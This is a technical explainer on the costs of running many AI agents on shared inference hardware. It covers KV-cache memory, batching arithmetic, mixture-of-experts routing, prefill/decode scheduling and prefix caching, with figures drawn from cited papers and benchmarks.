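# Running many AI agents on shared hardware: how the cost of each added agent falls, and what that means for oversight

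## What one agent instance uses, and which costs can be shared

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a reply. If the reply calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a file, the model receives the result and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

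Operators usually run many agents on one server or group of linked chips, which holds the model and works on the agents' tasks at the same time. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, can serve 256 coding-agent sessions at once on twelve of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its developers. The sessions share most of the costly equipment, so the hundredth agent on such a system costs much less than the first. This may be a problem for oversight, because sharing hardware does not reduce the human attention each agent needs, and because a hundred agents running on one model share its faults. The size and limits of the savings depend on what a single agent uses.

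### One turn of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a developer's request, such as repairing a failing test. A program on the developer's computer, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the developer's request. The harness sends the prompt to a server, which splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, which the model handles as a number.

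The server then runs the tokens through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. For every token, the model's layers compute keys and values, intermediate results that the model reuses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same token twice. Engineers call this first stage prefill. The whole input is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that the speed of arithmetic often limits prefill.

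In the next stage, decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights and the agent's KV cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the processor. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can move at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one pass over those weights takes at least 4 milliseconds, during which the arithmetic units are mostly idle. In practice it takes longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of about this size with a single stream of output and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth. Bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson count a 17-fold rise in the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips between 2012 and 2022, against an 80-fold rise in their arithmetic speed. A lone agent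 therefore leaves most of the chip's capacity unused, and other agents can use it.

If the model replies with a request to run the test suite, the harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so if its KV cache is still in place, the server processes only the new tokens. The computation for model calls then grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. OpenAI's engineers take care to keep the prefix unchanged. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which made the cache useless. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool request. Bolin calls everything from the developer's request to that message one turn.

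For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers had run with Claude Code and Codex. They divided the sessions into steps, each made up of one model call and the tool calls it produces. A request took about nine steps on average. In the median step, the server read 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. At the list prices for Anthropic's Opus models, such a step costs roughly 7 cents. Cached tokens account for 6 of those 7 cents, even though each costs a tenth as much as a new one. Across all the sessions, cached tokens made up 59.5% of the cost and written output 11.2%.

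So the typical coding agent processes little new input at each step and generates even less output. Most of its input is a long history from earlier steps. The developers in this collection were researchers who build computer systems, and other people may use agents differently. But vLLM's developers cite similar proportions for AgentX, a separate benchmark built from real coding sessions: a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, with more than 96% of the input already in the cache.

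### A copy of the model and an instance of it

A copy of a model is a set of weights in memory, while an instance is one running session with its own context and its own access to tools. People often speak of "starting another copy" of a model when they mean starting another agent. Anyone who counts agents needs to distinguish the two, much like the philosopher Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He distinguishes the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, and argues that a user talks to the virtual entity.

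The difference in size is very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, reports 1.6 trillion weights for the larger version, so one copy occupies 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes at half a byte to one byte per weight. Starting another instance usually doesn't require loading the weights again. The server opens a new context on the weights already in memory, allocates space for another KV cache, and adds the new request to the ones it is processing. Agents often start new instances themselves. In AgentX, 44% of the sessions include at least one subagent, a helper that the main agent starts to do part of the work.

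As text, an agent's history of 119,000 tokens takes up perhaps half a megabyte, and anyone who has the text can resume the conversation on any copy of the same weights, though the text alone doesn't restore the files in the sandbox. The KV cache for that history is much bigger. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 327,680 bytes per token for Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, which makes 39 gigabytes for one agent. A server can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, but it must then repeat the prefill. According to NVIDIA, this easily happens by accident, because an agent waits 2 to 30 seconds for a tool, and on a busy server that is long enough for other agents' data to push its cache out of memory.

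### A simple cost model

Let N be the number of instances on one deployment. A first approximation to their total cost is

C(N) = F + vN

where F is the fixed cost of holding the weights and keeping them in use, and v is the marginal cost, the cost of each added agent. The average cost per agent is

C(N)/N = F/N + v

As N grows, F/N shrinks towards zero, so the average falls towards v but never below it. The same formula works for memory, time and, with some care, money.

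Memory is the easiest case. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses Llama 2-13B, an older model, as an example. The model's weights take 26 gigabytes, and the KV cache for each context of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7. One agent needs 32.7 gigabytes, while eight need 79.6, or just under 10 each. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, call this average the "capacity footprint" of an agent request. With eight agents, the caches already fill two thirds of the occupied memory, so spreading the weights over more agents would save little. Shrinking each cache to a fifth of its size would save more, reducing the total for eight agents to 36.7 gigabytes, or 4.6 each.

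For time there are good measurements. Feng and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on four Nvidia A800 chips and timed the decode steps with 1 to 64 outputs in progress. A step took 5.69 milliseconds regardless of the number, plus 0.035 milliseconds for each sequence, plus about 0.008 milliseconds for every thousand tokens of context that each sequence had behind it. This formula matched all 18 of their measured combinations to within 2.8%. Dividing the step time by the number of agents gives the time that the hardware spends on each token it writes:

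| Agents decoding together | Time per token, 2,000-token contexts | Time per token, 32,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.74 ms | 5.99 ms |
| 8 | 0.76 ms | 1.01 ms |
| 64 | 0.14 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Floor (v) | 0.05 ms | 0.30 ms |

A single agent costs nearly the same in both columns, but the floors differ by a factor of almost six because each agent's own KV cache is part of v and grows with its history. At the 119,000 tokens of a median coding step, v would be about 1 millisecond. This is an extrapolation, since Feng and colleagues fitted the formula on outputs of up to 32,000 tokens and checked it at 65,000. If it holds, running six agents together is enough to bring each one's share of the fixed cost below its private cost. Adding agents still lowers the cost of each at that length, but by much less than a demonstration with short prompts would suggest.

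Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, rented an H100 at $6.98 an hour and sent requests to a small Llama model at increasing rates. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.32 at fifty, and the cost levelled off at $0.31 beyond that. The curve has the same shape as F/N + v, but it flattens because the chip is full. Until then, an extra agent adds almost nothing to the bill, because the rent is the same whether or not the chip is busy. At a hundred requests a second, the median wait for the first token was 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds at one a second.

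An operator who wants more agents than that has to rent another machine, load another copy of the weights and pay F again. Total cost therefore jumps with each new machine, but over a large fleet it grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. On average, each added agent costs the price of a full machine divided by the number of agents the machine can hold. This is much less than the cost of one machine per agent, but it does not fall to zero as the fleet grows. The two-term formula leaves out the network between chips, which matters for models too large for one chip. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a fuller model that includes it.

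### What still grows with every agent

The claim that resource use rises "without linear growth" therefore holds only for some resources, and arithmetic on new tokens is not one of them. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. That is about 100 billion operations per token, or about 100 trillion for the 1,089 new tokens of a median coding step, not counting attention to the long history. A hundred agents that each take such a step need a hundred times as many operations. But the server can store the weights once, read them once per decode step for all the agents in a batch (the requests it processes together), and process a stretch of context once if several agents begin with the same one.

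| Resource | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | Shared | One copy serves every instance until the machine is full |
| Weight reads | Shared | One read per decode step serves the whole batch |
| Arithmetic on new tokens | Private | Each agent reads and writes its own tokens |
| Arithmetic on common context | Shared, if the server arranges it | One prefill can serve all agents with an identical prefix |
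| KV cache memory | Partly shared | Agents can use one cache for an identical prefix and need their own for the rest |
| KV cache reads | Private in ordinary decoding | Each agent's next token depends on that agent's whole context |
| Sandbox memory | Partly shared | Sandboxes can start from one disk image, but each has its own working memory |
| Sandbox processor time | Private | Each agent's commands take their own time to run |

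The savings depend on the conditions in the table. In one system NVIDIA describes, instructions and tool definitions total about 32,000 tokens, and a lead agent starts four subagents with overlapping tool definitions. If the four subagents run on four different machines, each machine has to process the shared part itself, and the saving is lost.

Sandboxes vary just as much. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), 512 sandboxes start from one 1.1-gigabyte image, use at most about 200 megabytes of memory each, and together take 5% of the server's main memory. Agents that answer questions or search the web may need even less. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) explains that several of them can share one container (a lightweight sandbox) for their tool calls, while coding agents commonly get one each because they change files and leave programs running.

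Published measurements seem to disagree about whether the sandbox rows amount to much. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models and found that tools took up to 28.7% of the time on a benchmark with a lot of web searching. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the model accounts for only 40–45% of the time a task takes, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that sandboxes, retrieval and other outside components frequently dominate both time and cost. Some of the disagreement arises because *AgentCgroup* counts the start-up of containers and agents, which alone takes 31–48% of a task's time. Without start-up, tools take about 20% of the remaining time with one model and 35% with another, not far from Yuan and colleagues' maximum of 28.7%.

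Clock time is a poor guide to cost. Tools took 59.8% of the response time in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, but calls of more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time, and these slow calls include waiting for a subagent or for a person to answer a question. A waiting agent occupies memory but uses hardly any processor time. In *AgentCgroup*, running a test suite uses a lot of both, while looking through files uses little. For agents that mostly read and search, v consists almost entirely of KV cache and arithmetic on the AI chips. For agents that compile and test software all day, an operator also has to buy ordinary processors roughly in proportion to the number of agents, however many of them share the weights.

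## Batching: one reading of the weights serves many agents

Once a chip has fetched a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to one agent's token or to the tokens of several hundred agents. The number of agents that can usefully share one reading in a batch depends on how much arithmetic the chip can do in the time the reading takes.

The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second on ordinary matrices, half the rate NVIDIA (2024) lists for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip half of the entries. With a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, it can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A single agent needs only two operations for each one-byte weight, so it leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity unused during decode.

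### How long a decode step takes

A short formula gives the least time that one decode step can take:

t = max(2PB/F, (W + BK)/M)

- t is the duration of the step, in which every agent in the batch gets one new token.
- B is the batch size, the number of agents in the batch.
- P is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for any one token.
- F is the arithmetic rate of the hardware, in operations per second.
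- W is the number of bytes of weights that the hardware reads during the step.
- K is the number of bytes of KV cache that it reads for each agent.
- M is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.

The first term is the time for the arithmetic and the second is the time for reading memory. The hardware can do both at once, so the step lasts as long as the slower of the two. Erdil derives the formula for short contexts, where K is close to zero, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds the KV cache.

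Take a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights, and store it at one byte per weight. W in bytes then equals P. If the contexts are so short that K hardly matters, the two terms are equal when

B = F/(2M) = 1,979/(2 × 3.35) ≈ 295

The size of the model cancels out, but it still affects the speed, so the table below uses a model with 32 billion weights on one H100. The first three columns of results ignore the KV cache, and the last includes it for agents with 32,000 tokens of context each.

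| Agents in the batch | Step time | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, all agents | All agents, 32,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 ms | 105 | 105 | 93 |
| 30 | 9.6 ms | 105 | 3,140 | 637 |
| 295 | 9.6 ms | 105 | 30,900 | 779 |
| 600 | 19.4 ms | 52 | 30,900 | 789 |

With short contexts, up to 295 agents can share a machine and each still writes as fast as it would alone. Past that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, so 600 agents produce no more in total than 295, and each waits about twice as long for a token. Erdil concludes that an operator with more than 295 simultaneous requests should send the rest to another machine.

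The last column looks very different because of the BK term. Suppose the model has 64 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, made up of 128 one-byte numbers each. That comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or 4.2 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens. The chip needs 1.25 milliseconds to read those 4.2 gigabytes, and no other agent can use them. Dividing the memory term by B gives the memory time per token:

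W/(BM) + K/M

As in the simple cost model, only the first part shrinks as the batch grows. The chip can't produce more than about 800 tokens a second at this context length, no matter how many agents join, and 30 agents already bring it to 80% of that limit.

The crossover disappears once the context exceeds about 830 tokens. Each added agent brings 0.032 milliseconds of arithmetic per step in this model, and beyond that length, reading its KV cache takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory reading then grows faster than arithmetic as the batch grows, so the arithmetic units never become the limit. Coding agents, with histories of 100,000 tokens or more, are far beyond this point. An operator also can't reach the lower rows of the last column on one chip, because the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights leave room for only 11 such caches. Zhao and Liu treat memory capacity as a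 separate limit because a chip's memory can be full while it still has arithmetic and bandwidth to spare.

Compressing the KV cache lowers K and relaxes both limits, though it can make arithmetic the bottleneck. Some models, including Kimi K2.6, store a compact summary of the keys and values and do more arithmetic each time they use it. For Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, Epoch AI puts the crossover at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000 input tokens each, but at only 130 with 25,000. Those estimates assume the server processes every input from scratch, so in the longer case it reads 25 new tokens for each one it writes. The median coding step in Zhu and colleagues' sessions has only about four new input tokens per output token, because the rest of the input is already in the cache. Agents like these should therefore reach the arithmetic limit at larger batch sizes than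 Epoch AI's estimates suggest.

Real hardware is also slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared its version of the formula with 111 benchmark runs and found that it overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput. The results fit best when the chips were assumed to reach 65% of their listed arithmetic rate and 30% of their listed bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. If an H100 had the same efficiencies, its crossover for short contexts would rise from 295 to about 640 agents, even without counting the fixed delay. Reiner Pope, the head of a chip company, similarly advises operators to double or triple the theoretical batch size in *Reiner Pope*, his blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

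### Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts from which the router picks six, plus one that every token uses. This keeps P down to 49 billion, but tokens from different agents go to different experts, so W grows with the batch.

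Erdil estimates how quickly. If the router chose at random, the share of experts that a batch of B tokens uses would be

1 − (1 − 1/s)^B

where s is the number of experts divided by the number chosen for each token, here 384/6 = 64. A batch of 30 would use 38% of the experts and a batch of 300 would use 99%. Applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this means that a lone agent needs a reading of 49 billion weights per token, while a batch of 30 needs about 620 billion, or 21 billion for each agent. The saving is a factor of 2.4. In a dense model it would be a factor of 30.

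Routers don't choose experts at random. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 used 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 used 95%. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that at moderate batch sizes, the time a mixture-of-experts layer takes grows roughly in line with the number of different experts in use. So the first few dozen agents on a mixture-of-experts model slow each other down, which they would hardly do on a dense model with short contexts.

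After that, every step reads nearly all the weights, and further agents share the reading. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H100s, the formula gives a crossover of about 4,800 agents if each weight takes half a byte and 9,600 if each takes one byte, again ignoring the KV cache. The number of chips doesn't change the crossover, because each added chip raises F and M in the same proportion. By comparison, vLLM's twelve-chip deployment of this model serves 256 coding sessions. Even if all 256 wrote a token at the same moment, the average expert would process only four tokens.

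A batch of thousands needs many chips just to hold the KV caches, and the weights alone would fill ten H100s. Operators spread the weights out by expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. In the version that vLLM uses for most of its DeepSeek-V4 deployments, each chip serves its own group of agents and holds their KV caches, along with its own copy of the attention weights (the part of the model that reads the caches). When a token reaches an expert layer, the chip sends the token's intermediate result to the chips that hold the chosen experts, which do their part of the calculation and send the results back. The experts thus process tokens from all the chips together. Thirty-two chips with 150 agents each would form a batch of 4,800 for the experts, although no chip holds more than 150 caches.

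Exchanging results takes time, and any chip may have to send to any other. Pope explains that links between racks are typically about eight times slower than links within one, so operators try to keep each expert layer inside a single rack. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that hides much of the delay by dividing the experts into small groups and transferring the data for one group while the chips compute the results for another. This made general serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

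Batching favours operators with a lot of traffic. Patel, the podcast's host, asked Pope whether it pushes AI services towards centralisation. Pope calculated that a batch of 2,000 on a DeepSeek model, which he took to be less sparse than V4-Pro, would produce about 128,000 tokens a second. He put that at a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models. By that estimate, a company far smaller than Google can still fill a batch. But a laboratory or criminal group that runs 30 agents on a private copy of a very large model will pay much more per agent than a big provider does, even with identical hardware.

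### Keeping the batch full

The formula assumes that B agents are always ready for their next token. Early serving programs had trouble meeting this assumption because they ran each batch until its last reply was complete before admitting new requests. Agents' replies vary greatly in length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a median of 413 tokens for DeepSeek's model on the AgentX benchmark, with one reply in a hundred longer than 8,600. If a median reply shared a fixed batch with one of those long replies, it would finish after about 5% of the batch's running time, and its place would stay empty for the other 95%.

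Orca, a serving system from 2022, made a new schedule at every step instead. An agent leaves the batch as soon as its reply is complete, and a waiting one takes its place at the next step. Engineers now call this continuous batching. The server multiplies all the agents' tokens by the weights at once but calculates attention separately for each agent, because their contexts differ in length. Continuous batching suits agents well because they constantly leave to run a tool and come back with the result. It also keeps changing which agents share a batch, and this can slightly alter what the model writes.

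Pope compares the schedule to trains that leave every 20 milliseconds, whether or not they are full. A request that has just missed one waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next and another 20 for the step itself. He sets the interval at roughly the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once, because a longer step would only leave time to read the same data again. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second, so an agent on a chip whose memory is full gets at most about 42 tokens a second.

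Returning agents also bring new input, which needs prefill. A long prefill can delay everyone else's decode step, but the server can run the two together efficiently because prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs bandwidth. In chunked prefill, the server cuts the new input into pieces and adds one or more to each decode step. In Epoch AI's example with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a batch of 869 users would take about 2.2 seconds if the rack finished all the prefill before it started decoding, and 1.3 seconds if the two overlapped perfectly.

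The best size for the pieces of a prefill depends on which requests are waiting. By default, vLLM serves prefills in order of arrival, so a new prompt of tens of thousands of tokens can take up the whole allowance for many steps in a row while agents with only a short tool result to add wait behind it. In September 2026, vLLM's developers reported results from capping each request's prefill at 512 tokens per step. On Nvidia B300 chips with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total throughput rose by up to 93%, and the speed that 90% of users reach or exceed rose to about 2.3 times its previous level. The cap delays the first token of long requests. A new prompt of 50,000 tokens, for example, needs at least 98 steps before the reply can begin, and vLLM advises a higher cap where that delay matters. The delay mainly affects newly started agents that have no cached history, such as a subagent with a fresh context.

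Expert parallelism makes the problem worse. The chips have to exchange results at every expert layer, so they move in lockstep, and one chip busy with a prefill delays the whole group. vLLM addresses this by admitting prefills only at intervals, such as every fourth step, and at the same step on all chips. SGLang, another serving program, can force a few decode steps between one prefill and the next. Quilici and colleagues report that this raised output on AgentX by 141% and cut the longest pauses between tokens by 97%, but the median wait for a first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. They consider 5 to 10 seconds the limit for interactive use, so a setting like this makes sense only for agents that work for a long time with nobody waiting.

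### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Operators can also avoid the conflict by giving each stage its own machines. A prefill machine builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to a decode machine. Zhao and Liu argue that this should be the default for agents, because the two stages do such different numbers of operations per byte of memory read. They expect chip makers to build different chips for each stage.

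The operator must then decide how many machines of each kind to buy. vLLM's developers first run each kind alone and increase the load until the number of requests it finishes per second stops rising. They use those two maximum rates to calculate the ratio of machines at which neither kind waits for the other, then test the combined system at different loads. The right ratio depends on the length of the contexts, the share of input already in the cache and the number of agents, so a system that suits one group of agents may work poorly for another.

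Separation doesn't always help. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek's model, the best results on Nvidia's large GB200 and GB300 racks came from separate machines, but a pair of AMD servers gained only slightly at high load and did worse than a single server when replies had to be fast. Moving the caches can also cause errors that are hard to notice. In one test with a shared prefix of 127,500 tokens, SGLang's decode machines retrieved a planted fact correctly in only 2 of 128 cases, because parts of the cache had arrived in the wrong places. After a correction, they got all 128 right. Someone who ran only speed benchmarks, or watched only the throughput of a fleet of agents, would have missed this fault.

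### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

With long contexts, each agent added to a batch adds its own cache reading to the step, which slows every agent's replies a little. In the example with 32,000-token contexts, an agent alone on the H100 would get 93 tokens a second. With 11 agents, each would get 43, but the chip's total output would rise to about 470. Operators can choose a batch size between these extremes. Patel mentions coding services that charge six times the normal price for about 2.5 times the speed, which Pope explains mainly by smaller batches. Pope doubts that a "slow mode" could be much cheaper than normal service, because waiting longer doesn't reduce an agent's own arithmetic or cache reading.

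There is also a limit to how fast a model can run, however much is spent on chips. Splitting the weights over more chips shortens the time to read them, but the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a dense model, would run fastest on about 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second for each user.

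If memory allows, an operator can turn a service with a few fast agents into one with many slow ones by raising the permitted batch size, without buying anything. Someone who knows only how many chips a company owns can estimate the maximum number of tokens it could produce, but can't tell how many agents are producing them.

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity, and it can speed up agents that are already running. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a short input. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. With the right acceptance rule, tokens are chosen with the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding. If most guesses are accepted, the agent gets several tokens for each reading of the large model's weights.

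Checking the guesses uses arithmetic capacity that a larger batch would also need. With four guesses per agent, the large model processes five tokens instead of one, so the first term of the step-time formula becomes five times as large and the crossover for the dense model on the H100 drops from 295 agents to 59. In measurements, the gain disappeared even sooner. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a code-writing agent on Qwen-3-8B, a small dense model. With one request at a time, the better of two methods made it more than 2.5 times as fast, but with more than 32 at once, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. *JS²* (2026) found the same pattern on two kinds of Nvidia chip. The more powerful chip could handle a larger batch before the gain disappeared, but at high load even one guess per step made performance worse. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that rejected guesses waste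 little useful time while the arithmetic units are idle, but on a busy chip they take time away from useful tokens.

When a mixture-of-experts model runs a single agent, each guess may require experts that the step would not otherwise read. Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, timed more than 925,000 rounds of guessing with a 30-billion-weight coding model, always with one request at a time. The number of different experts in use predicted the checking time better than any other single measure, and the ideal strategy often cut the guesses short to avoid loading experts for tokens that the model would probably reject. In a large batch this extra loading nearly disappears, because the step reads almost all the experts anyway. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) adds that such models seldom reach the hardware's arithmetic limit. On a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, speculative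 decoding may therefore still speed up generation with several hundred agents in the batch, well past the point where it slows a dense model down. An operator of such a model can then run many agents and make each one faster, until the batch reaches the thousands or the KV caches fill the memory.

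## Reusing context that agents have in common

Batching lets agents share each read of the weights, but the step-time formula still gives every agent a separate KV cache. Much of the content of these caches is the same. Agents of one kind begin with the same instructions and tool list, a subagent may begin with the whole history of the agent that started it, and every agent resends its own history at each step. A server can process such text once and keep one copy if the text comes at the start of each context.

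### Why the beginning has to match

In a model's first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the keys and values in every later layer depend on the token and those before it, but never on the tokens after it. If two contexts begin with the same 10,000 tokens and run on the same weights, their KV caches for those tokens are the same, apart from small rounding differences, even if the contexts differ afterwards.

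Suppose the third token of a prompt is part of a date, and the date changes overnight. Every later token attends to it, so all the later keys and values change from the second layer upwards, although the later text is the same. The server has to process nearly the whole prompt again. Quilici and colleagues use this effect deliberately in AgentX. Their program replays the same recorded sessions many times, and it puts a unique marker at the start of each replay so that the server can't reuse the cache from an earlier one. An operator can accidentally prevent reuse in the same way, for instance by opening every agent's prompt with that agent's name, but can avoid this by putting the name after the shared text.

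The match has to be exact in tokens, so even appending text can break it. A tokenizer may merge the last characters of the old prompt and the first characters of the new text into one token. A program that tokenizes only the new text can then produce a different sequence from the one in the cache. TensorRT-LLM, a serving program from NVIDIA, avoids this by going back one whole token before the join. Quilici and colleagues report that, in a test, the result matched full tokenization at all 1,087 joins and the average processing time fell from 185 to 11 milliseconds.

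### Blocks, reference counts and the prefix tree

Early serving programs gave each request a single unbroken stretch of memory, big enough for the longest reply it might need. Most of that memory stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, found that as little as 20.4% of it held useful data. Requests also couldn't share memory, because each stretch belonged to only one of them.

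vLLM borrowed its solution from the way operating systems manage memory. It cuts the KV cache into blocks of equal size, typically 16 tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and these can lie anywhere in memory. Each request has a block table, which lists where its first 16 tokens are, then the next 16, and so on. Requests with the same beginning can have the same entries at the top of their tables. For every block the server keeps a reference count, the number of tables that point to it, and it frees the block when the count reaches zero.

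Sharing gets complicated only where contexts diverge in the middle of a block. Suppose each block holds four tokens, and two agents, A and B, continue the same seven-token prompt. The prompt fills one block and three places of the next, and both blocks have a count of two. When A writes its next token, it needs the free place, but B still uses that block. The server therefore copies the block for A and lowers the original's count to one, after which B can write into the original. This is called copy-on-write. A fork copies at most one block per agent, however long the shared history is. With 16-token blocks, a subagent forked from a history of 100,000 tokens starts with little more than a list of 6,250 block locations.

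The server also has to find out which contexts match. *SGLang* (2023) describes a technique for this called RadixAttention, which keeps caches after their requests finish and arranges them in a tree. Each branch represents a run of tokens and points to their keys and values. Contexts that begin the same way share a path from the root until they first differ. For a new request, the server follows the tree as far as the tokens match, reuses the keys and values along that path, and runs prefill on the rest. When memory runs short, it removes the least recently used leaf first, so a beginning that many agents share stays cached longer than the text that follows it.

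Prefix caching is now standard in model-serving software. Customers can share a cache too, but an unusually quick reply may then reveal to one customer that another has sent the same text. Sharing a cache requires identical weights, so agents on separately fine-tuned models ordinarily can't do it.

### What one agent saves over a session

Suppose a session has T turns and each adds a tokens to the context. (A turn in this section means a single model call, which Zhu and colleagues call a step.) Without a cache, the server processes a tokens in the first turn, 2a in the second and Ta in the last, which comes to

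a + 2a + … + Ta = aT(T + 1)/2

With a cache, it processes only the new tokens, aT in total. The share of the input it can reuse is therefore 1 − 2/(T + 1), which rises as the session gets longer.

In *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*, Qiao, Le and colleagues analysed 610 Codex sessions on a set of programming tasks. The median session had 33 turns, and the context grew by about 2,242 tokens per turn. For such a session, the formula gives 1.26 million tokens of prefill without a cache and 74,000 with one. That makes the reusable share 94.1%, close to the 94.2% they measured. Caching saves a somewhat smaller share of total computation, because each new token must still attend to the entire history.

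AgentX consists of 393 Claude Code sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded among the staff of their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They published its statistics in August 2026, and vLLM's developers added to them in September:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Turns per session, median | 43 |
| Input per turn, median | 142,000 tokens |
| Output per turn, median | 444 tokens |
| Share of input that a server could reuse | over 96% |
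| Pause between turns, median | 3.84 seconds |
| Sessions with at least one subagent | 44% |
| Subagents in those sessions, median | 4 |
| Running time of a subagent, median | 2.27 minutes |

The 175 sessions with subagents started 1,697 of them in total. The average is almost ten per session but the median is four, so a few sessions must have started far more. All the sessions come from one company, where people used agents for research and spreadsheets as well as code, but the reusable share is close to the share for Codex and to the 95.5% that the formula gives for 43 turns.

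The 96% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the server never deletes a cache and always sends an agent back to it. A server that reuses 92% of the input instead of 96% has to process twice as many tokens. However, the figure excludes any text that separate sessions share, because the anonymised data only show matching text within a session. Nearly all the reuse in AgentX therefore comes from an agent returning to its own history, or a subagent to its parent's.

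### A hundred subagents from one history

Forking extends the saving to many agents at once. For example, an agent might read a large code base into a context of 100,000 tokens and then start 100 subagents from that context, each of which adds 5,000 tokens of its own. With separate caches, the server would hold 100 × 105,000 tokens, or 10.5 million. With one copy of the common part, it would hold 100,000 + 100 × 5,000 tokens, or 0.6 million.

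Qiao and colleagues put the cache for 100,000 tokens of Kimi K2.5 at about 3.8 gigabytes, or 38 kilobytes per token. If the hundred subagents shared the cache for their common history, they would need about 23 gigabytes instead of 399. With Qwen2.5-72B, which uses 327,680 bytes per token, they would need 197 gigabytes instead of 3.4 terabytes. Prefill would also take less computation, because the server would process the common history once rather than a hundred times.

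If N agents share S tokens and each has P private tokens, the cache holds S + NP tokens. This matches the simple cost model, with the shared history as the fixed cost and each agent's private tokens as the marginal cost. In the example, an added subagent needs 190 megabytes of cache instead of 4 gigabytes, so memory use per agent can fall by a factor of at most 21. All the subagents also inherit any mistakes in the shared history.

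### Storing a prefix once and reading it once

Prefix caching reduces what the server stores but, in ordinary decoding, not what the chip reads. Zhao and Flanigan (2026), in *Read Once, Answer Many*, explain that each request's attention still goes through the entire prefix at every step, even when all the block tables point to the same place. If the hundred subagents all write a token in the same step, the chips read 399 gigabytes to use 23 gigabytes of data:

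| Arrangement | Cache in memory | Cache reads per step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | 399 GB | 399 GB |
| One stored prefix, ordinary attention | 23 GB | 399 GB |
| One stored prefix, shared-prefix attention | 23 GB | 23 GB |

At the bandwidth of one H100, reading 399 gigabytes takes 119 milliseconds, while reading 23 gigabytes takes 7 milliseconds. The chip's small cache avoids only a few of the repeated reads. *PAT* (Yi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a widely used attention program, measured on recorded traffic, loaded 4.3 to 8.7 times as much KV data as necessary.

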